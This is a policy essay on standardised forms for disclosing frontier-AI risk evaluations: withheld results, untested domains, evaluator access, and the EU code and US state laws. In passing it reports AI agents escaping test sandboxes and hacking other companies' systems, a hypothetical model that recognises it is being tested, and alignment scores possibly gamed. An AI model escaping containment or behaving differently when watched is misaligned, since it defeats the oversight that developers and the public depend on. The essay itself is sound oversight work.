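Under US freedom of information law, an agency can sometimes give an uninformative answer by refusing to confirm or deny that records exist. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. A journalist, Harriet Phillippi, later asked the CIA for records of its efforts to persuade news organisations not to report on the ship, and the agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court left room for such an answer but required the agency to explain its grounds publicly in as much detail as it could.

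Agencies also use the response to protect privacy, which works only if they give it uniformly. Suppose a newspaper asks the FBI whether it has an investigative file on a private citizen. If the FBI answered "no records" about people it had never investigated and refused to answer about everyone else, each refusal would reveal that the FBI had investigated that person. The Justice Department therefore advises agencies to give the response whether or not records exist.

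In the manipulation row, a Glomar response would read "we neither confirm nor deny that we tested for this". If all 100 developers wrote it, the reader's estimate would stay at 30%. Under a blanket rule on withholding, the public at least learns that 60 models were tested and 40 were not. A Glomar response hides that too, so it is close to a blank row on a form meant to show coverage. It might still make sense in a narrow area such as nuclear weapons, where the existence of a test could itself be classified.

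The response also stops working once people discuss the subject in public. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the same appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to confirm or deny that it had any records about drone strikes, because the president and other senior officials had already discussed the strikes publicly. AI developers would find it at least as hard to stay quiet. If a chief executive mentions a reassuring result from a nuclear-risk test in an interview, the company's next "neither confirm nor deny" will look more suspicious.

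### Do people actually draw these inferences?

All the percentages so far assume a reader who thinks carefully about why a report is silent. Real readers often don't, according to a laboratory experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021). One participant, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or leave the report blank. Another participant, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

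Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, whereas Grossman's reasoning implies that they should report every number above 1 and that receivers should read a blank as 1. How much senders withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the blanks. For example, if senders hid every 1 and 2 and reported everything else, a blank would be worth 1.5 on average, but a receiver who treated it as a random draw would guess 3.

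Unlike readers of model reports, the receivers knew for certain that the sender had seen a number, so Dye's uncertainty can't explain their mistake. Many of them didn't ask themselves why the report was blank. In the example of the 100 models, a reader who makes the same mistake leaves the estimate for a silent report at 30% when it should be 52%, which benefits a developer with a bad result.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback, and feedback is scarce in AI safety too. A receiver in a laboratory could learn the hidden number after each round and adjust, but someone who reads a system card with no manipulation section may never find out whether a result existed. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise research for a wider audience, concluded that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

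Cinema audiences seem to make a similar mistake with real money. Studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, usually because they expect poor reviews. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012) that these films earned more at the US box office than comparable films that critics had seen early, so some of the audience evidently did not take the missing reviews as a warning.

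None of this evidence directly tests the effect of a label. Readers who might overlook a blank can see from the word "withheld" that there is something to wonder about. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on personal information in *Hiding Personal Information Reveals the Worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016), which found that people thought badly of those who openly declined to answer a question, and often preferred people who admitted to something unsavoury. If readers treat AI developers the same way, the label would correct some of the complacency that Jin and colleagues observed.

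Readers could also overcorrect. Under a blanket rule, they should infer 30% from "withheld", the same as from "not tested", but they might well assume that the developer had something to hide. John and colleagues found that the harsh judgements depended on whether the person had chosen to hide the answer. That is a good reason for a "withheld" entry to state who required the withholding, because readers should react differently if the developer chose to withhold the result than if a government ordered it to.

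## What should the form ask, and who chooses the domains?

A form reveals an untested domain only if someone listed that domain in advance. An evaluator that tested a model for biology and cyberattack risks, but not manipulation, could draw up a form with two rows and fill in both truthfully. The form would have no blanks, and readers would not learn from it that manipulation was untested. Whoever fills in the form is a bad choice to pick the domains, because they can leave out any they would rather not discuss.

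### Who sets the list

The contract between an evaluator and a developer is probably the worst source for the form's list of domains, because it reflects what the evaluator is good at and what the developer will allow. In their September proposal on embedded evaluators, Charnock and colleagues recommend covering at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. Those topics make sense for an outside evaluator working inside the company, but a form that listed only them would omit biological weapons.

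Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, for example, covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October and the section on automated research in November. At that point, its *Updates* page listed no review of the weapons section. METR works mainly on AI systems that act autonomously, so the omission is not suspicious, but someone who read only METR's reviews couldn't tell whether any outsider had checked that section. If the form had a fixed list of domains, METR would write "not tested: outside the agreed scope" in the rows for chemical and biological weapons and name whoever did have them in scope.

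The developer's own safety framework is a better source for the list of domains. It is written before the results are known, and the developer already has staff and thresholds for the domains in it. But most frameworks cover only two to four domains, different companies cover different ones, and a company can drop a domain at the next revision. If a developer's framework never mentioned manipulation, its form would count as complete without a row for manipulation.

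A regulator can give every developer the same rows and punish any that leave one out. The EU's code of practice already names four risks that its signatories must assess. But rules take years to amend, each country may want its own list, and a government could be reluctant to add a row for something it does itself, such as surveillance.

Standards bodies can move faster, though they can't compel anyone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is labeled "version 1" and is expected to be updated as the science changes. Regular updates would suit a domain list too. But the companies that have to complete the form may have a lot of influence over such a body. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, for example, reflects the views of the forum's members, which are AI developers. These developers know the tests better than almost anyone, but they would also gain from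 a short list.

It would probably work best if a standards body drafted and revised the list of risk domains and a regulator made the current version compulsory. Developers could add rows from their own frameworks but not remove any. Contracts would determine who tests each domain, and if nobody had a contract for a domain, that would be noted in its row.

### How finely to divide the domains

A broad row can hide a lack of evidence about part of a domain. Anthropic, for example, used one heading for chemistry and biology, but nearly all the evidence under it was biological. It is reasonable to split a domain if readers could learn little about one half from a result in the other. A model's score on virology questions is weak evidence of its ability to help with nerve agents, so chemical and biological weapons should have separate rows.

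The same test could justify fifty rows, which would be too many. Most would be marked "not tested", people would paste the same sentence into all of them, and readers would stop looking. Narrow rows are also riskier to fill in, because writing "withheld" beside one family of viruses, rather than beside "biological weapons", suggests to an attacker where to start. The Frontier Model Forum thinks evaluators should publish the general domain of a biological test, but accepts that some may want to keep the sub-domain private, depending on the results.

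The rows in the public form should therefore stay fairly broad, and whoever fills in the form should state with each result which parts of the domain the tests covered. A biology entry might read "laboratory troubleshooting and DNA-order screening; nothing on toxins or on producing an agent in quantity". This gives readers most of the benefit of narrower rows without a longer form.

Any list will also go out of date. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A list drawn up a few years earlier, when people worried mostly about what users might do with a released model, could easily have had no row for what a model does inside the company that built it. One remedy is a blank row at the bottom of the form, where developers and evaluators describe any serious risk that the list omits. The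 standards body could read these entries every year and give a risk a permanent row once, for example, two organisations had raised it independently. Many developers would write "none", but if an incident followed, there would be a record that the developer had not foreseen it.

Changes to the list of domains should apply only to models whose testing has not begun, or a developer could lobby to remove a row after seeing its result. Each form should also carry the list's version number, so that readers comparing forms from different years can tell whether the list changed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's average score fell in a year when its indicators had also changed, which made the drop hard to interpret.

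### What has to accompany each entry

Six entries cover most situations.

| Entry | When to use it | What must accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Somebody ran a test and can interpret it | Parts of the domain covered, model version and safeguards, number of tasks, score with its uncertainty, a comparison, and the score that would have changed the conclusion |
| Inconclusive | Somebody ran a test that doesn't settle the question | The score anyway, why it settles nothing, and what kind of test would |
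| Not tested | Nobody ran a test | Whether the cause was access, time, scope or a judgement that the domain is irrelevant, with details |
| Relied on an earlier model's result | The developer thinks an old result still holds | The old model, date and score, and what has changed since |
| Withheld | A result exists but is not public | The reason, who required it, who holds the full text, and whether it changes the conclusions |
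| Not applicable | The model cannot cause the harm at all | The fact about the model that rules the harm out |

The details for "result" are there to stop a token test from filling a row. Suppose a developer asks its model three questions about chemical weapons and the model gets all three wrong. If the model's true success rate on questions like these is p, the chance that it fails n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that the test can't comfortably exclude:

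p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With three questions, p is about 63%, so a model that can answer more than half of such questions could plausibly have failed all three. With 40 questions, p is about 7%. A reader who knows the number of questions can see that the three-question test is nearly worthless. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes, likewise proposes that almost every evaluation should give a confidence interval. In its example, 83 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a true score from 74% to 89%.

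*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a good source for the minimum description because it was also designed to discourage superficial compliance. It asks about particulars, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than vaguely asking whether a report describes how the test was developed. Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller standard. For the threat, the minimum is to name the capability the test measures, the type of attacker, the route to harm and what the model would contribute. The form could borrow the minimums and leave the rest to the full model report.

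Clean results arguably need more detail than worrying ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts think evaluators should be more open when they claim that a model lacks a capability, so that others can check the claim. Clean results are also usually safer to publish.

Outside evaluators could also add a line to a result stating whether the developer has results that contradict it. OpenAI once gave METR this kind of assurance about its internal findings. The developer would only need to write one sentence, and this would make it harder to leave a reassuring outside result uncorrected while withholding a worrying internal one.

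"Inconclusive" will be a common entry for some domains. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies do report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also criticises companies for not making structured, standardised claims about risk that others could verify or falsify. A form would encourage companies to make such claims, but the accurate entry for loss of control may still be "inconclusive" for years, until better methods exist. Developers could also use that entry to hide a bad result, so they should have to publish the score with it. Readers could then judge whether "inconclusive" is a fair description of, for example, a model that changed twice as many minds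 as a trained persuader.

### When nobody ran a test

An outside evaluator that cites a lack of access should state what access it had. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposed three access levels that would make this easy to record. In the table, fine-tuning means training the model further on new data.

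| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Put questions to it before release, including a version without safety training; read its reasoning; switch its safety filters off | Fairly basic, such as its standing instructions, the topics left out of its training data and how its safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data and see the probabilities behind its choice of words | Also a detailed description of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
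| AL3 | Also full access to its internal states and its safety filters | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which is less time than AL1, the lowest level, requires. The form would therefore need a "below AL1" option. Developers can also give more of one kind of access than another. An evaluator might get AL2 access to the model, AL1 information and six days, and a single overall level would hide the six days. The January paper argues that one kind of access doesn't make up for another. Some hidden flaws, for example, are very hard to find by questioning a model, even for an evaluator who has seen all its training data. Evaluators should therefore report the three columns separately, including alongside their results,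 because a clean result after four days is weaker evidence than one after four weeks.

The form should also record whether the evaluator asked for more access. In the September proposal, Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant requests by default and to give the evaluator a specific reason for any refusal. Putting that reason on the form would make it public. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. Their report describes these limits, and a form would require every evaluator to do the same.

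The other reasons for not testing need less explanation. If there wasn't enough time, the entry should give the days needed and the days available. If the domain was out of scope, the entry should include who set the scope and whether anyone else covered the domain. "Judged irrelevant" needs an argument that a reader could dispute. For example, a developer might write that manipulation doesn't matter for a coding model, and a critic could reply that such a model might talk an engineer into approving unsafe code. "Not applicable" is for cases where there is nothing to dispute, such as voice cloning by a model that produces only text.

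Reliance on an earlier model deserves more suspicion. Developers release updates every couple of months, and repeating every test each time would be expensive, so some reuse is fair. The EU's code allows something similar for models that resemble one already shown to be safe. But small changes can add up over several updates. Suppose each update raises a model's true score on a chemistry test by 5 points, and each form cites the model before it. After four updates, the model would score 20 points higher, and nobody would have retested it. The entry should therefore always cite the model that somebody actually tested. It should also print the old figures, not just link to them, so that nothing gets lost between documents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* applies this rule to everything it grades.

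### The withheld entry

When a developer writes "withheld", readers have to take the gap on trust, so this entry needs the most support, starting with a reason. For embedded assessments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Another reason, raised by the AAIMES Network, is that later models may train on test questions that have been made public, which ruins the test. This justifies withholding the questions but not the score. Several of the other reasons also justify withholding a detail more often than a whole result, so the form should require developers to say which of the two they have withheld.

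The Frontier Model Forum sorts the contents of biological evaluations into three tiers:

- Evaluators publish the research question, the scientific domain, the methods in outline and the main findings.
- They share detailed threat scenarios, in-depth methods and detailed interpretation of the results only with trusted networks, such as government agencies and vetted researchers.
- They keep specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private datasets to those directly responsible, such as the developer or a government agency.

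The forum marks several items, including the main findings, as ones whose disclosure depends on the results. If a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, the developer may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like an overall risk level, though attentive readers may draw conclusions from that. The forum's summary doesn't mark the research question or the domain this way, so even under the industry's own guidance, the public should normally learn that a biological test took place. Developers can also share weaknesses more widely once they have fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. The form could likewise give every "withheld" entry a review date.

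*STREAM (ChemBio)* has the clearest rule on how to make up for an omission. A developer loses no marks for leaving out sensitive information, provided the model report states that the developer gave that specific information to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party supplies an attestation about it. In one of the paper's examples of redaction, a mark replaces four steps of a laboratory protocol and gives their length, about 600 words, so readers can see how much is missing without learning anything dangerous.

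METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show that the wording of an attestation matters a great deal. In October 2025, METR (2025) found that the redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models were justified on balance and that the public version indicated them accurately. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) read a version that included five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public one. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR covered four companies in one sentence, stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

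METR was open each time, but it answered different questions, and a hurried reader could take any of these statements as a general endorsement. A form could include the same four questions for every attester: whether they read the full text, whether the public version marks everything that is missing, whether the reasons for the omissions are good enough, and whether someone who read the full text would reach the same conclusion as someone who read only the public version.

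### What METR's autumn reviews told readers

The last of those questions, whether the withheld text changes the conclusion, is the hardest for a developer to answer about itself. In its public report in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic could have said in good faith that the withheld text didn't change the conclusion, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR, an outsider that had read both versions, gave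 a more useful answer.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and it based this view on far more information than the public could see, including the private report and extensive other non-public data. The review also described every redaction that was important to METR's conclusions.

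A companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), comes close to a completed "withheld" entry:

- **Reason:** Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.
- **Who required it:** Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information.
- **Who has seen the evidence:** METR.
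- **Effect on the conclusions:** METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for them.

METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is about as good as disclosure of an omission gets, but the public still cannot check the main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR admits that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different view. The form should therefore allow "unclear" as an answer to "Does it change the conclusions?"

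METR could tell readers all this because its terms allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Other evaluators may not have that right. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would get employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delayed result would need an entry such as "withheld until 1 March, at the developer's request", so that readers don't assume the test was never run.

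The September proposal describes a still stronger power, an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of all the findings. The public would learn only the purpose and dates of the assessment. On the form, the evaluator would write "withheld: the developer used its exit clause" in the row for every domain it had tested, which might make a developer hesitate to use the clause.

### A completed form

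Larch 4 is an invented general-purpose model. Its developer ran most of the tests and hired one outside evaluator to test for manipulation. The free row for unlisted risks would come below the listed domains.

| Risk domain | Entry | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Withheld | The results contain working laboratory steps. A government institute required this and holds the full text. It attests that the published rating, "high, released with extra safeguards", is fair. Review in 12 months. |
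| Chemical weapons | Relied on an earlier model's result | Larch 3 answered 31 of 120 questions correctly in March. Larch 4 has since had more training on scientific papers. |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not tested: out of scope | The developer's framework doesn't cover this domain, and no outsider had a contract for it. |
| Cyberattack | Result | The final version, with safeguards off, solved 22 of 60 tasks (95% confidence interval 26% to 49%). Professionals solved 41. The developer had set its threshold at 40 before testing. The tasks covered company networks but not industrial equipment. |
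| Automated AI research | Not tested: no time | The test takes 15 business days, and the team had 6. |
| Loss of control | Inconclusive | The model misbehaved in 4 of 500 scenarios but showed signs of recognising the test in 190. A test that it could not recognise would settle more. |
| Manipulation | Not tested: no access | The evaluator asked for a version without safety training. The developer refused, citing staff time. Model access below AL1, information AL1, 5 business days. |
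| Fake audio, images and video | Not applicable | The model produces only text. |

A narrative report on Larch 4 would surely have described the cyber result. It would probably have mentioned the 4 scenarios out of 500, perhaps without the 190, and the extra safeguards for biology. It might have added that chemical risk "remains low". But it would have left out information from five of the eight rows: that a biological result existed, that the chemistry score belonged to an older model, and that nobody had tested for nuclear weapons, automated research or manipulation. None of these omissions would have required a false statement. A more candid developer would have disclosed some of this information, so the count of five depends on the report imagined here.

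The choice of list matters just as much. If the rows had come from the developer's framework, and it covered only biology, chemistry, cyberattack and automated research, the form would have had four rows, all filled, and would not have recorded the refusal to give the manipulation evaluator a proper version of the model. If the rows had come from the outside evaluator's contract, there would have been only one.

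### The case for optional fields

Reuel and colleagues, who left the fields of their *Evaluation Cards* optional, would object to most of this. They designed the cards after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing 12 people who run or use evaluations. Besides the duplicated work and poor uptake, they complain that checklists are tiring to fill in and leave information scattered across documents that nobody can compare. They propose instead software that collects what evaluators have already published and puts it into a common format. They deliberately left out details that are unlikely to appear in published documents.

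Such software can often find the prompt or the number of questions in an existing paper, but it can't fill in a row for an untested domain. If nobody tested Larch 4 for nuclear weapons, the software will find no document, just as it would if the developer had run the test and withheld the results. Someone who knows whether the test was run has to fill in that row. Reuel and colleagues would leave decisions made before a test to other tools, such as preregistration, where researchers publicly commit to a plan in advance. A developer could preregister the domains it intended to test, but readers would still need a fixed list to notice which ones the plan left out.

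The form should take little work to complete. It has eight rows and requires six details for each result, so it needs at most 48 short answers. The form for Larch 4 needed far fewer because only one row held a full result. Describing ten biology tests to the full STREAM standard would take well over a hundred answers. The STREAM team wrote sample answers for its criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. Running the tests takes far more work than reporting them, and the form doesn't require anyone to run one.

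Poor uptake is a harder objection to answer, and evaluators who resent a compulsory form could fill it with stock phrases. However, the poor uptake that Reuel and colleagues describe was largely where compliance was voluntary, and their own audit found that voluntary reporting leaves out most of what readers need. These findings are a reason to doubt voluntary forms, though they don't show that compulsory ones would do better.

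Gaming is probably the most serious worry. The AAIMES Network expects evaluators to use templates increasingly and considers them useful, but warns that overly rigid approaches can encourage gaming or hold back new methods. A developer that has to fill in the chemistry row may run the easiest test that qualifies. Requiring more description makes this harder, but it also adds to the burden that Reuel and colleagues warn about, and at some point developers will write "not tested" to avoid the paperwork. The best compromise is probably a compulsory entry in every row, a short minimum for results, and optional fields for everything else. A developer that found even this too much could write "not tested: no time", and readers would know that nobody had checked that domain.

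## Which AI laws and standards already require such statements?

None of the main AI laws or standards requires the full reporting template. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers comes closest, because it sets a short list of risks that every signatory has to assess. But most of what developers write about those risks goes to a regulator and isn't published. California requires developers to explain anything they redact from a published document, but doesn't give them a list of risk domains to address. The voluntary standards mostly cover how to describe a completed test.

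These laws and standards differ in whether they fix the list of risk domains, require an entry for a domain that nobody tested, make the writer declare what they withheld, and let the public read the statements.

### The four risks in the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most powerful capabilities. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet those duties. Companies that sign it get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Those that don't must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

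By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek were not listed as signatories.

The safety and security chapter is the one that matters here. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted it for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and they note that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have models advanced enough for the chapter to apply. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and its Appendix 1.4 lists four risks that signatories must assess for every model it covers:

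- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must analyse each of the four risks on a fixed list, and the analysis must include model evaluations. A developer therefore can't just write "not tested" beside manipulation and give a reason, as it could on the form for Larch 4. This removes the worry that an easy "not tested" option would lead developers to test less.

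The list also covers domains that a developer's own framework leaves out, such as manipulation, which OpenAI's framework omits. Its first category includes nuclear weapons, which had no section in Anthropic's September system card.

The categories are broad, however. The chapter doesn't require separate entries for the four kinds of weapon, so a developer could fill most of the first category with biology tests. Automated AI research comes under loss of control rather than having its own category. The definition of manipulation is fairly narrow. It covers attempts to influence large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so it would probably exclude a coding model that persuaded one engineer to approve unsafe code.

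Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, a requirement somewhat like the blank row at the bottom of the form. The chapter lists many examples, including major accidents, threats to privacy, damage to public mental health and the concentration of power. Signatories must describe how they searched, but the chapter does not explicitly require them to list every risk they considered and rejected. A reader of the report may therefore be unable to tell whether a developer dismissed a risk or never thought of it.

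### What goes into the report to the regulator

Before releasing a model, a signatory to the code writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. This report is separate from the system card that the company publishes.

Under Measure 7.3, the report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. Developers must also describe the tasks, the scoring and how they got the model to perform at its best. If they ran two manipulation tests and one went badly, they can't report only the other. Developers decide which results are relevant, but it would be hard to argue that a bad result on one of the four listed risks is irrelevant.

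The same measure requires at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The word "random" matters, because a developer choosing its own examples could pick five reassuring ones. Five samples are too few to reveal rare behaviour, though. Larch 4 misbehaved in 4 of 500 scenarios. The chance that at least one of those four turns up among five random transcripts is

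1 − (496/500 × 495/499 × 494/498 × 493/497 × 492/496) ≈ 4%

The AI Office would need about 260 of the 500 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one. It can ask for a larger sample. Developers must also include any transcript that materially affects how the risk looks, but this rule depends on them to recognise such a transcript and hand it over.

Developers must report what access, time and other resources they gave to their own testers and to outsiders. The chapter treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues proposed the same period as the minimum for their lowest access level. If an evaluator had only five days, the developer would have to include that in the report, even if it left it out of its public account.

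Measure 7.1 also calls for a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave, including the topics on which it should refuse to help. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, suggests finding omissions by comparing the specification with the company's advertising, its safety framework and the evaluations in its report. The AI Office could check for missing tests in much the same way. If a company's framework promises a particular cyber evaluation but its report gives no result, the Office should ask the company why.

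### Having to explain why no outsider tested the model

Measure 7.4 is the code's clearest requirement to report that something was not done. Signatories must normally use independent outside evaluators as well as run their own tests. If no outside evaluator took part, the signatory must justify this in the report, and the chapter accepts only two reasons: the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or the signatory searched and found nobody qualified.

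To use the second reason, the developer has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, so running out of time would not be enough. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

The two rules may leave a loophole. The duty to use outside evaluators applies to each systemic risk, but the duty to explain their absence applies if no outsider was involved in the evaluations. If a developer hires an outsider for biology and nobody for manipulation, it has arguably broken the first rule. But on a literal reading, it doesn't have to explain why manipulation had no outside evaluator, because an outsider took part in the biology evaluation. A form with a row for each risk would remove this ambiguity.

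The chapter has a more direct rule about missing information in its section on serious incidents. When a model is involved in one, Measure 9.2 lists nine things the developer must report, such as the harm, the chain of events and the root cause. If the developer doesn't yet have some of this information, it must say so in the incident report. The drafters could have applied the same rule to evaluations, requiring developers to record when they have no result on a particular part of a risk.

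### Relying on an earlier model

The "similarly safe or safer" rule, in Appendix 2, saves developers from repeating work on models that pose no new danger. A new model qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
- On light benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, the new model scores no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin of error.
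- The developer knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The developer must explain in its report how the model meets these conditions. This is stricter than the entry "relied on an earlier model's result", because it requires at least a light test of the new model. It also partly addresses the problem of small gains adding up, because a model that scored five points higher than its predecessor on a chemistry test would normally fail the second condition.

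However, developers may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and they make that judgement themselves. Any model that was on the market before the chapter came out can serve as the reference model, even if nobody assessed it under the code, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

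A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluator for that risk. The developer may not have to publish a summary of its report either, so the public could be unable to see the result or the reason for relying on an old result.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Measure 7.7 requires developers to give the AI Office the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Developers can't redact trade secrets, or biological protocols that would be dangerous to publish, since they can send the report through a secure channel. "Withheld" should therefore rarely appear in the regulator's copy. The chapter doesn't specify whether or how developers must mark national security redactions.

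The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days. In that case, the company must send an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the decision to release the model and describe any important changes in the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the full evaluation results. People could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees its manipulation test results.

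The public gets much less, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but not a separate result for each of the four risks. Companies can remove material to protect those safeguards or sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to mark what they removed.

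A developer could thus give the AI Office 30 pages on manipulation and tell the public only that it "assessed systemic risks and found them acceptable". The AI Office might not accept so thin a summary, but someone who read only that sentence would know no more about manipulation than a reader of the hypothetical report that never mentioned it.

Companies have had to follow the Act's rules for new general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission's powers to request information, access models and order recalls date from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Those cases are about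 containment, so they may not settle how complete a model report has to be.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its own safety framework, and their results. It must also state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so a developer that used none presumably has to say so.

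The statute defines catastrophic risk, and the definition works as a loose domain list. It covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve one of the following:

- a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a model carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
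- a model evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover political manipulation or a model that helps a human hacker who stays in charge throughout. The law also doesn't require a separate entry for each risk in the definition, so a developer can summarise its assessments together and doesn't have to include an entry for a test it never ran.

SB 53 is clearer than the EU code about redactions. A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, which is very close to a "withheld" entry with a reason. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so it remains available if someone with the legal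 power to see it asks.

However, the rule applies to information that a developer redacts from a document, and the law requires only summaries of the assessments. A developer that publishes an internal assessment with a paragraph about a failed safeguard blacked out has to explain the redaction, but one that writes a new summary without mentioning the safeguard has arguably redacted nothing. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover the worst summaries, but a summary that only leaves something out is not obviously misleading.

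New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. A framework describes how a developer plans to assess risks, but readers need a report on each model to learn which tests took place.

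Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor with access to internal records could notice a test that the public report leaves out, if the audit includes checking for such omissions.

### What outside evaluators promise

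These laws mostly bind developers. The nearest equivalent for outside evaluators is AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published its principles for applying the standard to its own work.

Several of these principles resemble entries on the form. If SecureBio believes its access was too limited to assess some relevant aspect of a model, it says so in its public report. It also states which versions of the model it had, how long it had access, and how any limits on access likely affected its judgement of the risk. No law requires METR or anyone else to disclose this much, and these details cover most of what a "not tested: no access" entry should contain.

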